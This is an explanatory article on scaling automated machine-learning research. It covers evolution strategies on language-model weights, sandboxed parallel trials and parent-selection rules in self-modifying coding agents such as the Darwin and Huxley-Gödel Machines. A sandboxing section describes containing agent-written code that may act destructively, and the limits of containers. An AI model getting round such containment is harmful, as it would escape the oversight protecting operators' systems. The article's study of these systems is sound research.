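As trials take more computing, it makes sense to put more work into each proposal. A single agent completed 2.26 Parameter Golf trials an hour, or one every 27 minutes, although training took at most ten minutes. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) used a cheaper model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write each training script and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, to repair faults before the script ran, because a mistake could waste hours of computing on several GPUs. Opus also suggested a new direction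 when progress stalled.

*AutoResearch-RL* (2026) changes both the training recipe and the language model that writes edits to it. After each experiment, reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that edits like the successful ones become more likely. The system can also stop a bad training run early.

### Carrying small gains to full scale

A faster kernel is useful in a large training run if engineers have timed it on the same chips and matrix shapes that the run uses. But a training recipe that works better in a five-minute run may not work better over several weeks.

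Halving the batch size, for example, gives the model roughly twice as many updates from the same amount of text. Early in training, the model has a lot to learn and even a rough update helps. Later, the extra noise in small batches does more harm. A large cluster also needs large batches to keep all its chips busy. The biggest gain in the autoresearch session, which came from halving the batch size, may therefore be among the least likely to carry over to larger training runs.

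A search that uses short runs can also reject changes that would help in longer ones. A hobbyist at The New Guard ran 127 autoresearch experiments on a laptop GPU and found that only changes that made the model faster lowered the loss, while every more sophisticated technique raised it. When there is time for only a few updates, anything that slows them down is a disadvantage.

Some simple mathematics shows how a real gain can reverse. Researchers often approximate a language model's loss as

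L(C) = E + A·C⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computation used for training, E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, A sets the size of the removable part, and b sets how quickly it shrinks. Let C = 1 be the small run. Suppose the old recipe has A = 1.00 and b = 0.10, and an edit changes these to A = 0.95 and b = 0.09. In the small run, the edit lowers the removable loss by 5%. At about 170 times the computation, the two recipes are equal. At a million times, the edited recipe's removable loss is 9% higher. A million times a five-minute run on one GPU is about 83,000 GPU-hours, which is modest by the standards of leading models.

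If the edit lowered A and left b unchanged, it would keep its 5% advantage at every scale. A single small run cannot distinguish between these cases because it measures the loss at only one value of C. Testing at several sizes helps, and Karpathy recommends trying the best ideas on larger and larger models. He took about 20 changes that an agent had found on a 12-layer model and applied them to a 24-layer one, where they made training about 11% more efficient. This is encouraging, but doubling the number of layers is a small increase compared with the one needed to reach the size of a leading model.

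Population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, avoids the problem by searching during the training run. It trains many copies of a network in parallel with different settings. From time to time, it replaces the weights and settings of a weak copy with those of a strong one, then changes the settings slightly. The search can produce a schedule of settings, such as a learning rate that falls as training progresses. But it requires many copies of the full run, which is impractical for the largest models.

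### Changing the weights directly

A search can also change a trained model's weights directly instead of the training code, but this is difficult because there are billions of weights. Evolutionary model merging, which researchers at Sakana AI introduced in 2024, avoids this problem by mixing existing models and evolving only the mixing proportions and the order of the layers. The researchers combined a Japanese language model with models trained for mathematics. The merged model could solve mathematical problems in Japanese.

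Evolution strategies are an older family of methods that can change every weight. They make many slightly altered copies of the model, test them all, and move the weights towards the copies that did well:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(Nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

- θ is the list of all the model's weights.
- N is the number of variants tested for each update.
- εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
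- σ sets the size of the changes, so that variant i has the weights θ + σεᵢ.
- Fᵢ is the score of variant i, usually measured relative to the average.
- α is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move.

For example, suppose a model has one weight and σ = 0.1. Four variants have ε = 1.2, −0.7, 0.3 and −0.8, and they score 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. After subtracting the average, the scores become 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. The products Fᵢεᵢ add up to 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19, and dividing by Nσ = 0.4 gives 0.475. The best-scoring variant had a higher weight and the worst-scoring one had a lower weight, so the formula raises the weight, by 0.00475 if α = 0.01.

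The sum approximates the gradient, g, the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a small change, a variant scores about F(θ) + σ(ε·g). Multiplying this by ε and averaging over many variants removes the first term, because ε averages to zero, and leaves σg from the second. Dividing by σ gives g. No variant survives to the next round, but each one affects the update in proportion to its score.

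Random changes suit weights better than program code, and they are easy to test in parallel. In standard training, machines that share the work have to combine their gradients, each of which contains one number for every weight. For a model with seven billion weights, that is 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. With evolution strategies, each machine only has to send the score of its variant. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which every machine has the others' random seeds, the starting numbers that determine what a random-number generator produces. Each machine can therefore recreate every random change εᵢ and compute the same update.

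Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to adjust every weight in language models with up to eight billion parameters, with only 30 variants per update. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The method beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models. GRPO has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the better answers.

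Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same implementation of evolution strategies with a different implementation of GRPO, and the advantage of evolution strategies disappeared. The table shows accuracy on Countdown for the two models that appear in both papers. For Qiu and colleagues, it shows the better of two GRPO settings.

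| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, evolution strategies did about equally well in both experiments, while GRPO did much better in the second. The original advantage of evolution strategies may be due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline. Across four tasks and both models, GRPO scored higher than evolution strategies in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by less than five percentage points.

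Abdi and colleagues also found that when they trained the Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10% from its peak. It kept falling after progress on Countdown had nearly stopped. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

A formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) suggests why the weights move so far. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and 30 random directions, the error in the estimated gradient is about 750 times as long as the gradient itself. Training still works because nearly all of this error points in directions that hardly affect the score. Along the gradient, the typical error is only about a quarter of the gradient's length. But changes to the weights that don't affect Countdown could still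 damage other abilities.

This explanation for the forgetting is plausible but unproven. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the evidence comes from one model, one small training set and one test of earlier abilities. The model may have overfitted. The same paper reports that evolution strategies let models solve a broader range of reasoning problems than GRPO does. If this result holds more widely, models trained with evolution strategies could be useful proposers, since a search benefits from varied suggestions.

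Later work has made much larger populations practical. Ordinarily, each variant of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, can build the noise from one random column, a, and one random row, bᵀ, which takes only 8,192. For an input x, the altered matrix W then gives

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(bᵀx)

so all variants can share the large matrix W and each needs only a small correction. This lets a GPU test many different variants at up to 91% of the speed at which it normally runs the model. Using 32 GPUs for 12 hours, Sarkar and colleagues raised the score of a model with 14 billion parameters from 13% to 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

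Kaya and Hashemi then made the method more efficient. EGGROLL tests each random direction twice, once by adding the noise and once by subtracting it. Their version tests each direction once and compares its score with the other variants' average. With equal running time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none. On a 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 7.9 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

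Training a model from scratch this way still takes a great deal of compute. Sarkar and colleagues trained a tiny language model with more than a million variants per update. It reached a lower loss than a similar-sized transformer trained by the standard method on batches of the same size, but used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Evolution strategies currently look more useful for adjusting a trained model, particularly when many GPUs can test variants at once.

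| Layer | What varies | Time per trial | How the trial is scored | What has been shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools and control logic | 10 to 200 task evaluations in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of test tasks solved | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench tasks |
| Low-level code | Kernels, scheduling rules and circuits | Seconds to about 100 hours of computing | Speed or efficiency, with checks that the results are correct | A 23% faster kernel and 1% less training time for Gemini |
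| Training recipe | Architecture, batch size, learning rate and other training code | 5 minutes of training in autoresearch, about 27 minutes in all for Parameter Golf | Loss, accuracy or time in a short run | About 11% more efficient training after a move from 12 to 24 layers |
| Weights | Up to billions of numbers | One batch of answers per variant, with 30 to over a million variants per update | Usually the share of correct answers | From 13% to 30% on AIME 2024 for a 14-billion-parameter model |

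## Running many trials at once in sandboxes

A search over scaffolds needs far too many test runs to do them one at a time. Each working child in the Darwin Gödel Machine attempts at least 60 tasks, so 100 such children require at least 6,000 task evaluations. The evaluations don't depend on one another, so a search can run as many at once as its machines and model access allow.

### What a sandbox contains

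The usual sandbox is a container, a group of processes with its own file system and no access to the rest of the machine. It starts from an image, a stored copy of all the files a task needs. For a SWE-bench task, these include the project's code from just before the bug fix and the library versions that worked with it. When the attempt ends, the search saves the agent's code change and deletes the container. The next attempt starts from the same image, which the first attempt could not alter.

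*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and includes a sample request. The request names the container image for a bug in Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, and allows the container four processor cores and 4,096 MB of memory. The container stops after five idle minutes. It can download packages from the public Python repository, but the system blocks the JavaScript equivalent.

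One reason to sandbox each trial is that two children can be compared fairly only if they work on the same files with the same resources. Otherwise, a child might score higher because an earlier one left a repaired file behind. Network rules help too, since an agent with unrestricted internet access could download the finished bug fix.

The other reason is containment, because the agents write and run code that nobody has read. The published version of the Darwin Gödel Machine requires Docker, a container program. In its instructions, Zhang and colleagues warn that model-generated code may behave destructively, though they think overtly malicious actions are very unlikely. Containers are an imperfect barrier because all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. DeepSeek therefore runs its containers inside virtual machines, which have their own kernels.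 For security-sensitive tasks, it can give each sandbox its own small virtual machine, but this uses more memory and makes the sandbox slower to start.

### Images and start-up

Each SWE-bench task needs its own image because the bugs come from different points in the projects' histories. The original images for the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks take up 684 GiB. Epoch AI, a research group, cut this to 67 GiB, and cut the 500 images of SWE-bench Verified from 189 GiB to 30 GiB.

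The saving came from reorganizing the images' layers. A machine stores each layer once, however many images use it, but the original build put large files in the top layer, which differs for every task. In a typical image for the web framework Django, the project's version history took up 291 MB of a 330 MB top layer. Epoch AI moved it to a lower layer that many Django tasks share, and the top layer shrank to 40 MB.

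With the smaller images, Epoch AI ran all 500 Verified tasks in 62 to 73 minutes on one machine with 32 processor cores, or about one task every eight seconds. At that pace, the 60 tasks for one child would take eight minutes, and 80 children would take about 11 hours.

Starting a container also takes time. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured about 90 seconds of preparation per task, a quarter of the average attempt's time. They replaced the container with a private directory and a small Python environment, which took 24 seconds to prepare. This works for many Python projects, but tasks that need special system software still require a container.

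Delivering images to thousands of sandboxes is difficult. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on training a language model, reports that public image registries block requests at this scale and that the downloads saturate the network. DeepSeek avoids full downloads by fetching data only when a container needs it, since programs rarely read most of an image. In the images that Huang and colleagues sampled, running sandboxes read only 4% to 13% of the data. When they started 8,192 containers on ten machines, the whole job took about 35 minutes with on-demand fetching, and over an hour when the containers had to download complete images first.

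One production unit of DeepSeek's system, with about 160 machines, has run 380,000 sandboxes at once and can create more than 5,000 a second. The machines can run this many because a sandbox does little while the language model generates the next command. About 90% of the sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request.

DeepSeek uses these sandboxes to train and evaluate models, but an evolutionary search over coding agents would put a similar load on them. Image delivery should be easier, because a search can give every child the same tasks, while a typical DeepSeek job runs only about three containers per image. The 6,000 evaluations for 100 children would need only 60 images.

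### Rounds, asynchronous search and islands

In a synchronous search, every trial in a round must finish before the next round begins. Suppose four machines each test one child, and the tests take 10, 12, 18 and 40 minutes. The round lasts 40 minutes, so the machines are available for 160 minutes in total but work for only 80. If every round looks like this, the search completes 48 trials in eight hours. An asynchronous search, which starts a new trial as soon as one ends, would complete about 96.

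Larger rounds waste more time, because they are more likely to include a very slow trial. Half of DeepSeek's containers last 17.4 minutes or less, but the slowest 1% last more than three hours. A round of 100 trials with the same spread would have a 63% chance of including at least one that took over three hours. A time limit caps the wait, though it also cuts off agents that solve hard tasks slowly.

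The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, uses the asynchronous arrangement. The disadvantage of this arrangement is that each new proposal has to ignore the trials still in progress. In *AGAR*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how out of date the proposals were in a system that evolves programs. With eight trials running at once, an average of six other results arrived between the start and end of a trial, and in the worst case 22 did. The average is close to seven because each of the other seven workers usually finishes about one trial in that time. If the pattern holds for 100 workers, a typical child would come from an archive nearly 90 results out of date. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes experiments with full asynchrony and leaves open how best to balance speed against up-to-date proposals.

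Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compromise in *FlashEvolve* by making a search over prompts asynchronous. With a model on their own hardware, the asynchronous search produced 3.5 times as many new prompts per minute as the original. But over half an hour, its scores improved only 1.43 times as fast, averaged over three tasks. The ratio ranged from 0.88, slower than the original, to 2.27.

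Part of the loss may come from outdated proposals. Hu and colleagues compared keeping them, discarding the oldest, and having a language model revise them to fit the current archive. Revision did best on the one task tested, while keeping and discarding gave similar results. A search over weights can't revise a proposal this way, because the proposal is a list of random numbers. The method in *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) discards results that are too many updates old and applies the rest, unchanged, to the current weights.

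AlphaEvolve uses islands, which are mostly separate populations that occasionally exchange a few variants. Each island can have its own machines, and a slow trial holds up only its own island. Islands are mainly used to preserve variety, because in a single population the descendants of an early leader can crowd out other lineages before those have had time to improve. Exchanges need to be rare enough that the islands don't behave like one population, but frequent enough for good ideas to spread.

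The evidence for islands is mixed. Exchanging kernels helped the parallel AVO searches. But *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvolve, an open-source system with islands, with a greedy search that always built on the best program. Both used the same prompts and 512 model calls. The greedy search had a higher average score in seven of eight combinations of model and task. A budget of 512 calls may be too small for islands, since each island gets only a fraction of them.

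### What more children per round can find

With enough machines, a round of 1,000 children takes little longer than a round of ten. To see what the extra children are worth, suppose that their true gains over the parent follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the tests measure these gains perfectly. The best of *n* children lies below a given level only if all of them do, so

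P(best ≤ μ + xσ) = Φ(x)ⁿ

where Φ(x) is the probability that one child lies less than x standard deviations above the mean. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected best:

| Children tested | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | – |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

Each row takes ten times as much compute as the one above and adds a smaller improvement, because exceptional children are rare. In a normal distribution, about one in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 740 more than three, and one in 32,000 more than four. Adding a few more children per round helps very little. Going from seven to nine raises the expected best from 1.35 to 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, and an evolutionary system called ELITE did no better overall with nine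 children per round than with seven.

Splitting the same 1,000 trials into ten rounds of 100 children can improve an agent more than running them all in one round. Suppose the first parent solves 40% of tasks, and children do two percentage points worse than their parent on average, with a standard deviation of two points. The best of 1,000 children is then 4.5 points better than the parent, which takes the agent to 44.5%. The best of 100 is only 3.0 points better, but it becomes the next parent, so ten rounds add 30 points and take the agent to 70%.

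This large advantage for depth depends on improvements adding up, so that an improved parent's children have the same spread of gains as before. In reality, the easy improvements run out, but gains would have to shrink very fast for the single round to do better. If μ is zero and each round's gain is a fixed fraction of the previous round's, ten rounds of 100 do better unless that fraction is below about 23%.

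The calculation also assumes perfect measurement and ignores dead ends, where the best child of one round is a poor starting point for the next. A search that uses several parents can escape a dead end, but each parent then has fewer children.

With 1,000 machines, the ten rounds of 100 also take ten times as long as the single round and leave 900 machines idle. Using all the machines in every round would raise the expected total from 25σ to 32σ if μ is zero, a 29% increase for ten times the computation.

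### Width and depth in experiments

Depth helps less in real searches than in this calculation. Xing and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of children per round while keeping their product, the number of model calls, constant. The task was to write programs for geometry problems, with scores scaled so that the best published answer counted as 1. With 128 calls, the best combination scored up to 0.12 higher than a single round. The benefit nearly disappeared once scores were close to 1.

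They summarized the results with the formula

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a·log T + b·log N + c·log T·log N

where V is the score, so that 1 − V is the remaining gap. On packing circles into a square, an 8-billion-parameter model had a = −0.60, b = −0.50 and a value of c close to zero. Doubling the number of rounds therefore closes about 34% of the gap, and doubling the number of children closes about 29%. For a second problem, which involved the distances between 16 points, c was clearly negative. That means rounds and children make each other more useful, and a balanced split worked best. Xing and colleagues suggest that the model seldom thinks of the right kind of algorithm for this problem, so the search needs many children to find it and then several rounds to refine it.

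*Frontier-Eng* (2026) reports a small advantage for depth, meaning more rounds in a single search, on ten engineering tasks. The experiment divided 256 evaluations equally among independent searches and kept the best result. Relative to the best configuration, one long search scored 1.00, two and four searches scored 0.99, eight scored 0.97 and sixteen scored 0.91. Running eight searches in parallel would take about an eighth as long as one long search and score only 3% lower, which is often worthwhile. The best depth varies, however. In one task Oved and colleagues studied, the best number of rounds was well below the number researchers commonly use.

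The most informative measurements come from *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an asynchronous search run at Meta. Its agents wrote machine-learning programs for 30 past competitions, and each agent had its own GPU. Eight GPUs completed about eight times as many experiments as one. The table shows the average percentage of human competitors that the system would have beaten.

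| Setup | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, every program written from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four GPUs did much better than one, but eight did no better than four after the first few hours. In the last row, where no agent could build on earlier programs, eight GPUs gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours and ended up about level with the single-GPU run that allowed it.

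At equal cost, parallel search held up well. Eight GPUs for three hours scored 59.9 and one GPU for 24 hours scored 56.8, a difference within the margin of error. The parallel search used the same amount of GPU time but finished 21 hours sooner. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to runs with up to eight GPUs:

P = 100·g/(g + 1), with g = 0.973·log(2.631t + 1)·log(4.854N + 1)

Here P is the percentile, t is the time in hours, N is the number of GPUs, and the logarithms are to base 10. For a 24-hour run, the formula gives percentiles of 57, 64, 70 and 74 for one, two, four and eight GPUs. Extending it to 16 GPUs gives 77. These searches improved solutions to outside problems, so the numbers may differ for agents that modify themselves.

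### Limits to the speed-up

Some steps can't run in parallel. Amdahl's law gives the consequence: if a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* workers make the whole job faster by a factor of

S(n) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

However many workers there are, the speedup stays below 1/s, where s is the fraction of the one-worker time spent on steps that must run sequentially. Suppose a parent takes 15 minutes to write a child, which then attempts 60 tasks of ten minutes each. One worker would need 615 minutes. Only the writing is sequential, so s = 15/615, or 2.4%, and the limit is a factor of 41. With 60 sandboxes, all the tasks run at once and the job takes 25 minutes, about 25 times as fast as with one worker.

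The Darwin Gödel Machine's ten-task screening adds another sequential step, because the other 50 tasks have to wait for it. The job then takes at least 35 minutes, for a speed-up of less than 18 times. The screening is still worthwhile because it avoids running the other 50 tasks on broken children. Even if many children are written at once, a single lineage of ten generations would take at least 350 minutes, because each parent has to exist before its child.

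Measured speed-ups also fall short of the number of workers. *TreeThink* (2026) reports that eight concurrent workers searching for mathematical proofs were 5.0 times as fast as one, and 16 were 8.1 times as fast. If the entire shortfall at 16 workers came from work that must be done sequentially, that work would be about 6.5% of the total, and by Amdahl's law the speed-up could never exceed about 15. The parallel runs also solved slightly fewer problems, an average of 16.25 of 32 with 16 workers, compared with 18.5 with one.

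For scaffolds, limits on language model use may slow the search before a shortage of sandboxes does. Epoch AI's hour-long runs used 100 to 150 million tokens each, or roughly two million a minute, and needed unusually high limits on model calls. At the same usage per task, 6,000 task evaluations would take 1.2 to 1.8 billion tokens. With a limit of two million tokens a minute, they would take 10 to 15 hours, even if every evaluation had its own sandbox.

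Scheduling faults can also cancel out the benefit, sometimes without warning. Li and colleagues discovered during development that their parallel trials were running sequentially because they shared an evaluator that could handle only one trial at a time. Leaving the scheduling to the agent is also risky. In an experiment in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent started three training runs in parallel, mistook their empty logs for a sign of failure and canceled all three after 52 minutes. Agents that could run jobs in parallel spent their time on problems like this and did worse than agents that worked sequentially.

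Even when the trials run smoothly, several children in a wide round may test the same idea. *TurboEvolve* (2026) explains that separate model calls with similar prompts can return nearly identical programs, because no call has access to the others' output. If 100 children represent only 30 distinct changes, the search still runs 100 tests, but the expected best falls from 2.5 to about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. To reduce this duplication, TurboEvolve requests several different programs in one call. A search can also give each call a different parent or a different failed task, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, or remove duplicate programs before testing.

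## Choosing which versions to build on

Giving each proposal a different parent requires a rule for picking parents. The obvious rule is to modify the best version found so far. This works as long as a single change to that version can raise its score, but the search gets stuck when reaching a better version requires going through a lower-scoring one first.

Suppose a coding agent solves 50% of its tasks with a tool that rewrites whole files. A modified copy with a more precise editing tool solves only 46%, because its prompt still describes the old tool. Correcting the prompt would raise that to 58%. A search that always modifies the top scorer never makes this correction, because the 50% agent still scores higher. It keeps modifying that agent, and more and more of the changes repeat ideas that have already failed. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*,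 call such problems deceptive, since a search has to go through low-scoring designs to reach the best ones. The rule also makes no allowance for chance in the scores, so a version that got lucky can remain the top scorer for many rounds.

SICA, a self-improving coding agent from 2025, always builds on its best version so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored about ten points lower on SWE-bench when it followed the same greedy rule. Greedy search can still do well on a small budget, as it did in a comparison with OpenEvolve's island-based search.

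### Archives and grids

The simplest archive stores every version that runs. This takes almost no resources, but the search then has to choose among dozens of candidates. After 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive held 42 agents.

MAP-Elites, the method that AlphaEvolve borrows for its database, keeps only the best version of each kind. Mouret and Clune's basic procedure is short:

1. The designer picks a few features that describe a version, such as the length of an agent's code and the number of model calls it makes per task. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells.
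2. The search generates some starting versions, tests them and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the occupant and tests the copy.
4. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own features if that cell is empty or the occupant scored lower. Otherwise the search discards it.

With four ranges for code length and five for model calls, the grid has 20 cells. A short agent that makes few calls and solves 35% of its tasks keeps its cell even if a much longer agent solves 55%, because the two are in different cells and don't compete. Both are equally likely to be chosen as the next parent.

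A grid can help even if the designer wants only one good agent. The best agent with long code may descend from one with short code, and a search that kept only agents with long code would have discarded that ancestor. Mouret and Clune report that the method often found better overall solutions than standard algorithms on problems ranging from neural networks to soft robots. They posted the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so the exact results deserve some caution.

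The main drawback of a grid is the number of tests it requires, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. Three features with ten ranges each give 1,000 cells. Testing one coding agent per cell on 60 tasks would take 60,000 task evaluations, and most cells would need many attempts before they held anything good. A grid is therefore much more practical for programs that run in seconds than for coding agents. The designer also has to guess which features matter. If code length, for example, has nothing to do with how an agent solves problems, a grid based on it preserves variety that isn't useful.

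### The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no grid. It draws parents at random from the whole archive, and Zhang and colleagues define each agent's weight in the draw as

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

where αᵢ is the agent's score between 0 and 1, and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 for weak agents to near 1 for strong ones. Dividing an agent's weight by the sum of all the weights gives its chance of selection. For an archive of three agents:

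| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Child factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 1/5 | 0.100 | 41% |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.119 | 49% |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.047 | 1/2 | 0.024 | 10% |

B is the most likely parent, although A scores much higher. If A, like B, had no children, its chance of being chosen would be 78%. The search excludes agents with perfect scores because they have no failures to learn from, but any other agent can be chosen.

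The 0.5 in the formula is a fixed midpoint. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the weight by 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 3%, so once most agents are strong, their weights are nearly equal. Later systems move the midpoint. *Hyperagents* (2026) recalculates it from the current scores in the archive, and *RSI-Opt* (2026), which evolves instructions for agents that design training algorithms, uses the archive's median. With the midpoint at 0.85 and the same steepness, an agent at 0.9 gets 65% more weight than one at 0.8.

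The child factor is also crude. Children that cannot edit code don't count, so a parent that keeps producing them loses no weight for it. Working children all count the same toward the discount, whether they are far better or far worse than the parent.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) applies a similar weight to agents that write computer-checked mathematical proofs. Each accepted child can become a parent without waiting for the rest of its generation. In all these systems, the formula is still a researcher's guess. *Hyperagents* leaves open whether a self-improving system could reliably find a better one.

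### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula treats a high score as a sign that an agent will be a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that scores are a poor guide to this. An agent may solve many tasks with code so tangled that its children struggle to change it, while an agent with simpler code may score lower but be easy to extend. They therefore propose judging an agent mainly by its lineage, which includes the agent and all its descendants. The method is named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who called such a group a "clade".

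Some later work supports the same conclusion, though less strongly than it first appears to. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents evolved algorithms for reinforcement learning, keeping three parents per round. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent's best descendant beat the other's. The strongest descendant came from a parent other than the top scorer in 11 of 21 rounds, but with three parents, chance alone would produce about 14 such rounds. The score therefore seems to have been slightly informative. The comparison also covers only parents that had already scored well enough to be kept.

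The same experiment provides stronger evidence for keeping weak parents at all. Of 33 selections in which the parent was worse than the standard algorithm GRPO, 27 eventually led to a descendant that beat GRPO.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports a more controlled test, which used one fixed procedure to modify the best agents from four self-improvement methods. The top-scoring parent did not have the children with the largest average improvement in any of the four combinations of benchmark and scaffold tested. That would happen by chance about 32% of the time, and a strong parent also leaves its children less room to improve. If the goal is the best final agent, the children's own performance matters, not only their improvement over their parents.

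Ideally, a search would know how good the best agent in each lineage will be when the budget runs out. Wang and colleagues call the expected value of this quantity clade-metaproductivity. Since nobody can know it in advance, their system estimates it from the tests so far:

lineage estimate(a) = successes in a's lineage / attempts in a's lineage

This example uses six agents from the middle of a larger search. P and Q have two children each, and none of those children has children yet.

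| Agent | Own results | Lineage results | Lineage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| P's first child | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| P's second child | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Q | 4 of 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| Q's first child | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Q's second child | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula would make P more than three times as likely to be selected as Q, because P's own score is much higher. The lineage estimate ranks Q above P because Q's children did well and P's did badly, but it also ranks Q's second child above Q. For an agent without children, the lineage estimate is its own score, so the new rule changes nothing until an agent has descendants.

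### How the Huxley-Gödel Machine spends its budget

The Darwin Gödel Machine creates a child and tests it straight away on at least ten tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine separates these steps. At each point it either creates one child or gives one existing agent one more task. It can therefore stop testing an agent that has failed its first few tasks and use the budget on a better one.

To choose a parent, it uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing promising options against uncertain ones. For each agent, the search draws a plausible success rate at random, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The draw comes from the distribution

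Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F))

where S and F are the successes and failures in the agent's lineage. The more tests a lineage has, the closer its draws stay to its estimate. An untested lineage can draw almost anything, so it gets a turn now and then.

The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and rises, which makes the draws less random towards the end. In the example, the rate drawn for P would be higher than the rate drawn for Q about 6% of the time at the start of a run, 1.5% of the time with half the budget left, and almost never with a tenth left.

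The search chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only that agent's own successes and failures. Better agents therefore get more tests.

A separate rule determines whether the search creates a new agent or tests an existing one. If N is the number of tests so far, the search creates a child whenever the number of agents is no greater than N^α, with α = 0.6 in the experiments. That allows about 16 agents after 100 tests, 55 after 800 and 220 after 8,000, so the average number of tests per agent rises from about 6 to 15 and then 36. If every child got the full 60 tests that the Darwin Gödel Machine gives a working child, 800 tests would cover only 13 children.

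With so few tests for each agent, choosing the final one by its raw score would be risky. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates a distribution for each agent's true success rate from that agent's own results, then picks the agent with the highest score at a low percentile, which Wang and colleagues set to the 1st. An agent that solved 9 of 10 tasks scores 53% by this measure, while one that solved 45 of 60 scores 60% and is chosen, even though its raw score is 75% rather than 90%.

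### How well the lineage estimate works

Wang and colleagues checked whether the measure each method uses to choose parents predicted later success. For every agent in a finished search, they correlated the method's prediction with the highest score among the agent's descendants. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more task evaluations.

| Prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
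|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: lineage estimate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The lineage estimate is ahead in every column, but most of its lead on SWE-bench depends on the weighting. Without the weighting, its figure is 0.51, against 0.41 and 0.44 for the others.

To keep the answer out of the prediction, the researchers left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing its best descendant. This is sensible, but an agent with only one child then has no results left to predict from, so the correlation can only cover agents with several branches. Those agents are also not independent cases, because an agent, its parent and its grandparent often have the same best descendant.

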